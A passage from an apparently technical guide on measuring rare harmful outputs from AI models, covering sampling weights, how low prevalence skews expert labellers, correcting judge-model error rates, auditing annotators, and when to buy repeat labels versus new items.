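The second option satisfies the rule but makes poor use of the labels. If 10% of 1,000 choices from a pool of one million are random, each random choice gets a weight of about 10 and each top-ranked choice gets a weight close to zero. The estimate is then little better than one from the 100 random labels alone. If an item's chance of being drawn rises gradually with its score, more of the labels get a useful weight.

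The correction assumes the model wasn't trained on the labels used to test it. If it was, the estimate will look too good even with the right weights, so a team should keep its audit labels out of the training data.

Using the same weights during training can make a model worse. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved simple models such as linear regression, in which every example affects the whole fit. For neural networks, the weights often had no benefit or did harm, because they removed a bias towards informative examples that helped the networks generalize. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also got a worse model when they reweighted their card-fraud labels.

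## Errors experts make when harmful cases are rare

The estimates in the previous section treat every expert label as correct. But experts make mistakes, and the rarity of harmful cases affects both how often they make them and how much each mistake distorts the estimates.

### Missing what seldom appears

People who search images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) described this low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many tasks, making targets rarer has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

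For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe spent nine months slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists, where only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory and missed 12%. Nearly half of the cancers missed at work were ones that all six found in the laboratory. False alarms were less common at work (20%, compared with 27%), but chance could explain that difference.

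Besides the share of cancers, the two settings differed in that laboratory findings did not affect any patient's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should have made the radiologists more careful at work than in the laboratory.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average increase in the evidence people wanted may be overstated, because smaller studies reported larger increases and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

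Most of these comparisons used target rates of 2% to 5%, far above 1 in 5,000. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study with rarer targets, in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

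### Widening the definition of harm

Scarcity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a label more broadly. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. In further experiments, the shift occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer or told them to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people seemed to reduce the shift but did not remove it.

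The same thing happened when participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals, a task closer to content labelling. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. An expert deciding whether an answer gives too much detail about a poison faces a similarly vague boundary.

Feedback seems to determine which error people make. In dot experiments by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), people widened the category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they learned the correct answer each time. People learn from feedback how rare the targets are and that most of their mistakes are false alarms.

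*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes a similar test in which 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, looked for abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, professionals who got feedback became more reluctant to report them, but less so than novices who got feedback. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. Just knowing that a disease is rare can also make people reluctant to report it, which may explain the missed cancers in the hospital.

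A team labelling model outputs can create a similar drop by accident. If it first labels active learning batches that are 40% harmful and then moves to a random audit, the share of harmful items falls to almost zero. Experts rarely get feedback, because their own label is the best answer available, but they usually know that harm is rare, so it is hard to predict which way their judgement will shift. Mixing the audit items with the active learning items, without showing experts which is which, would avoid the sudden change.

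The team can also measure these errors by mixing in outputs whose correct label it already knows, as Evans and colleagues did with scans. If experts catch 45 of 50 known harmful outputs, the estimated recall of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Having experts relabel some of their early items would show whether their definition of harm had changed.

These errors are hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. That is a poor trade when harms are rare. In a pool of one million outputs with 200 harmful ones, raising recall from 70% to 90% would catch 40 more harmful outputs, but raising the false alarm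 rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add about 1,000 false alarms.

### How the mix of items changes what a label is worth

If an expert catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones, the reliability of the labels depends on which outputs the expert sees.

| Outputs shown | Share harmful | "Harmful" labels that are right | "Safe" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.02% | 15% | 0.002% |
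| Flagged by the keyword filter | 15% | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Active learning batch | 40% | 99.8% | 6.3% |

In 1,000 random outputs, the expert raises one false alarm and correctly flags 0.18 harmful outputs on average, so a single "harmful" label in a random sample is probably a mistake. In 1,000 outputs from the active learning batch, the expert correctly flags 360 harmful outputs, misses 40, and raises less than one false alarm on average.

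A false alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic, especially for the difficult outputs that active learning selects. If the expert wrongly flagged 5% of safe outputs, 92% of the "harmful" labels in the active learning batch would still be correct, compared with 0.4% in a random sample.

### Correcting a measured rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Pinterest uses for its labelling model, can also correct for experts' errors. It subtracts the false alarm rate, F, from the measured rate of harmful cases and divides the result by R − F, where R is recall. Measuring R and F for experts requires comparing their labels with a better standard, such as the considered verdict of a panel.

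*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge model that decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The judge had 87.1% recall and a 3.2% false alarm rate. With those figures, the correction hardly changes a measured rate of 20%, but it lowers 8% to 5.7% and 5% to 2.1%. It would make any measured rate below 3.2% negative.

The same thing happens when the imagined expert labels 1,000 random outputs. If the expert labels none of them harmful, the corrected rate is −0.11%. One "harmful" label gives a corrected rate of zero, and two give 0.11%, more than five times the true rate. Corrected rates are also unreliable when the error rates used to calculate them are poorly measured. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false alarm rate for one film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four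 corrected rates were negative.

The correction also becomes unstable when R − F is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, one judge's R − F was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models in such a case can make the more accurate one look clearly worse.

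When harms are rare, even a small difference in a judge's false positive rate between models matters. Suppose two models both produce harm at a rate of 0.02% (1 in 5,000), but a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the first model's safe replies and 0.2% of the second's. A team that used 0.1% to correct both rates would estimate 0.02% for the first model and 0.13% for the second.

No correction can help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of AI agents that handle transactions recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate, so people have to label some of the outputs themselves. They should label them without seeing the judge's verdict, because knowing it can make them more likely to agree with it.

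### Auditing the people who label

When harm is rare, plain agreement with an auditor is as misleading as accuracy, because someone who labels everything safe will almost always agree.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI therefore stopped relying on random audits. For each category, auditors checked 10 random items that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false alarms, and 10 that the detector had scored above 50%, to find harmful items the annotators had missed. They then calculated the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

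Suppose auditors confirm eight of the 10 items in the first group. In the second, they find seven harmful items, five of which the annotators had labelled harmful. If the annotators made no false alarms in the second group, the audit contains 13 correct finds, two false alarms and two misses, for an F1 of 0.87. Samples this small give imprecise estimates, and eight correct labels out of 10 are compatible with a true precision anywhere from 44% to 97%. The audit also can't reveal harm that both the annotators and the detector missed.

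Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it too depends on the mix of items. For two experts with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, whose mistakes are independent, the results would be:

| Outputs shown | Plain agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 0.02% harmful | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| Active learning batch, 40% harmful | 92.7% | 0.84 |

The experts are equally good in both rows. A team should therefore compare kappas only between sets with similar shares of harmful items.

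Markov and colleagues also searched for mistakes in labels they had already collected. They split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it hadn't seen. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random sample. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled every flagged item. This method can find isolated mistakes, but if annotators misunderstand a rule throughout the data, both models may learn the same mistake and agree with the wrong labels.

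### Mistakes and real disagreement

An expert who overlooks a misplaced decimal point in a dose will probably change the label when a colleague mentions it. But two experts may both understand an account of a historical poisoning correctly and still disagree about whether the account is harmful.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse red-teaming datasets. The paper argues that teams define harm through the prompts, categories and measures they choose. The practitioners' backgrounds affected whether they saw red-teaming as exploration or classification. Existing datasets also define harm differently. One uses people's preferences between replies and another uses a fixed list of harms, so the same reply could count as harmful in only one of them. The interviews don't show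 how often experts disagree for these reasons, but they suggest that collecting more labels won't always resolve the disagreements.

OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and disagreements, then added clearer definitions and examples to its instructions. This makes labels more consistent, but a consistent definition can still leave out harms that other people would recognize. If experts still disagree about the definition, a team can report a rate for each one. In the earlier audit, 60 of the 300 flagged outputs were labeled harmful, which gave a rate of 0.02%. If a broader definition raised the count to 90, the rate would be 0.03%.

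### A second opinion or a new item

Each repeat label uses budget that could have gone to a new item. In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found that when labellers make mistakes, repeat labels can improve both the data and the resulting model, though not always. They also found that relabelling carefully chosen items generally works better than relabelling everything.

If three people label an item independently and each is right with probability q, their majority is right with probability

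q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

Taking the majority vote of three labels raises 70% accuracy to 78% and 90% to 97%. But with a budget of 1,000 labels, three labels per item cover only 333 items. In a batch that is 40% harmful, with experts who are 90% accurate, majority votes would identify about 130 harmful outputs, compared with 360 from single labels. A team that wants to collect examples should therefore label new items.

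Second opinions are much more useful for "harmful" labels from a random sample. Only about one in 1,000 outputs gets this label, so checking them takes little extra work. Across the whole pool of one million, the first expert would label about 1,180 outputs harmful. A second expert who made independent mistakes would confirm that label for 162 harmful outputs and one safe one. But if the second expert repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about a quarter of the confirmed labels would be right.

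*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) simulated budgets with 1 to 500 raters per item, using real ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety. When the goal was to match the majority vote, adding items helped more than adding raters. Capturing the range of opinion often took more than 10 raters per item. About 1,000 ratings could give reproducible results if the team divided them well between items and raters, but the aim was to compare models, not to find rare harm. With 10 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only 100 items, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly contain no harmful cases.

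### Why uncertain items attract wrong labels

Uncertainty sampling selects items that are hard for the detector to classify, and these are often hard for experts too. Suppose experts mislabel 2% of clear items and 30% of borderline ones. If 1% of the pool is borderline, they mislabel about 2.3% of a random sample. If 60% of an uncertainty-sampling batch is borderline, they mislabel about 19% of it.

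Pelicon, Karan and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Labeled Data for Comment Moderation Using Active Learning*, used three selection methods to find wrong labels among comments on a Croatian news site. Each method chose 50 comments per round for 10 rounds, and an annotator relabelled them. At least 10% of the labels changed in every round, and with one method about half changed. Two of the methods clearly beat random selection, but they no longer clearly did so when the researchers kept the original labels.

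The study doesn't show how much the selection methods raised the error rate, because it gives no comparable figure for randomly chosen comments. Many of the original labels were also wrong because busy moderators never read the comments, which were counted as inoffensive by default. Still, a team using active learning should reserve some second opinions for borderline items, including those labelled safe. It should not use the error rate from those items to correct a rate measured on a random sample, where most items are easier to judge.
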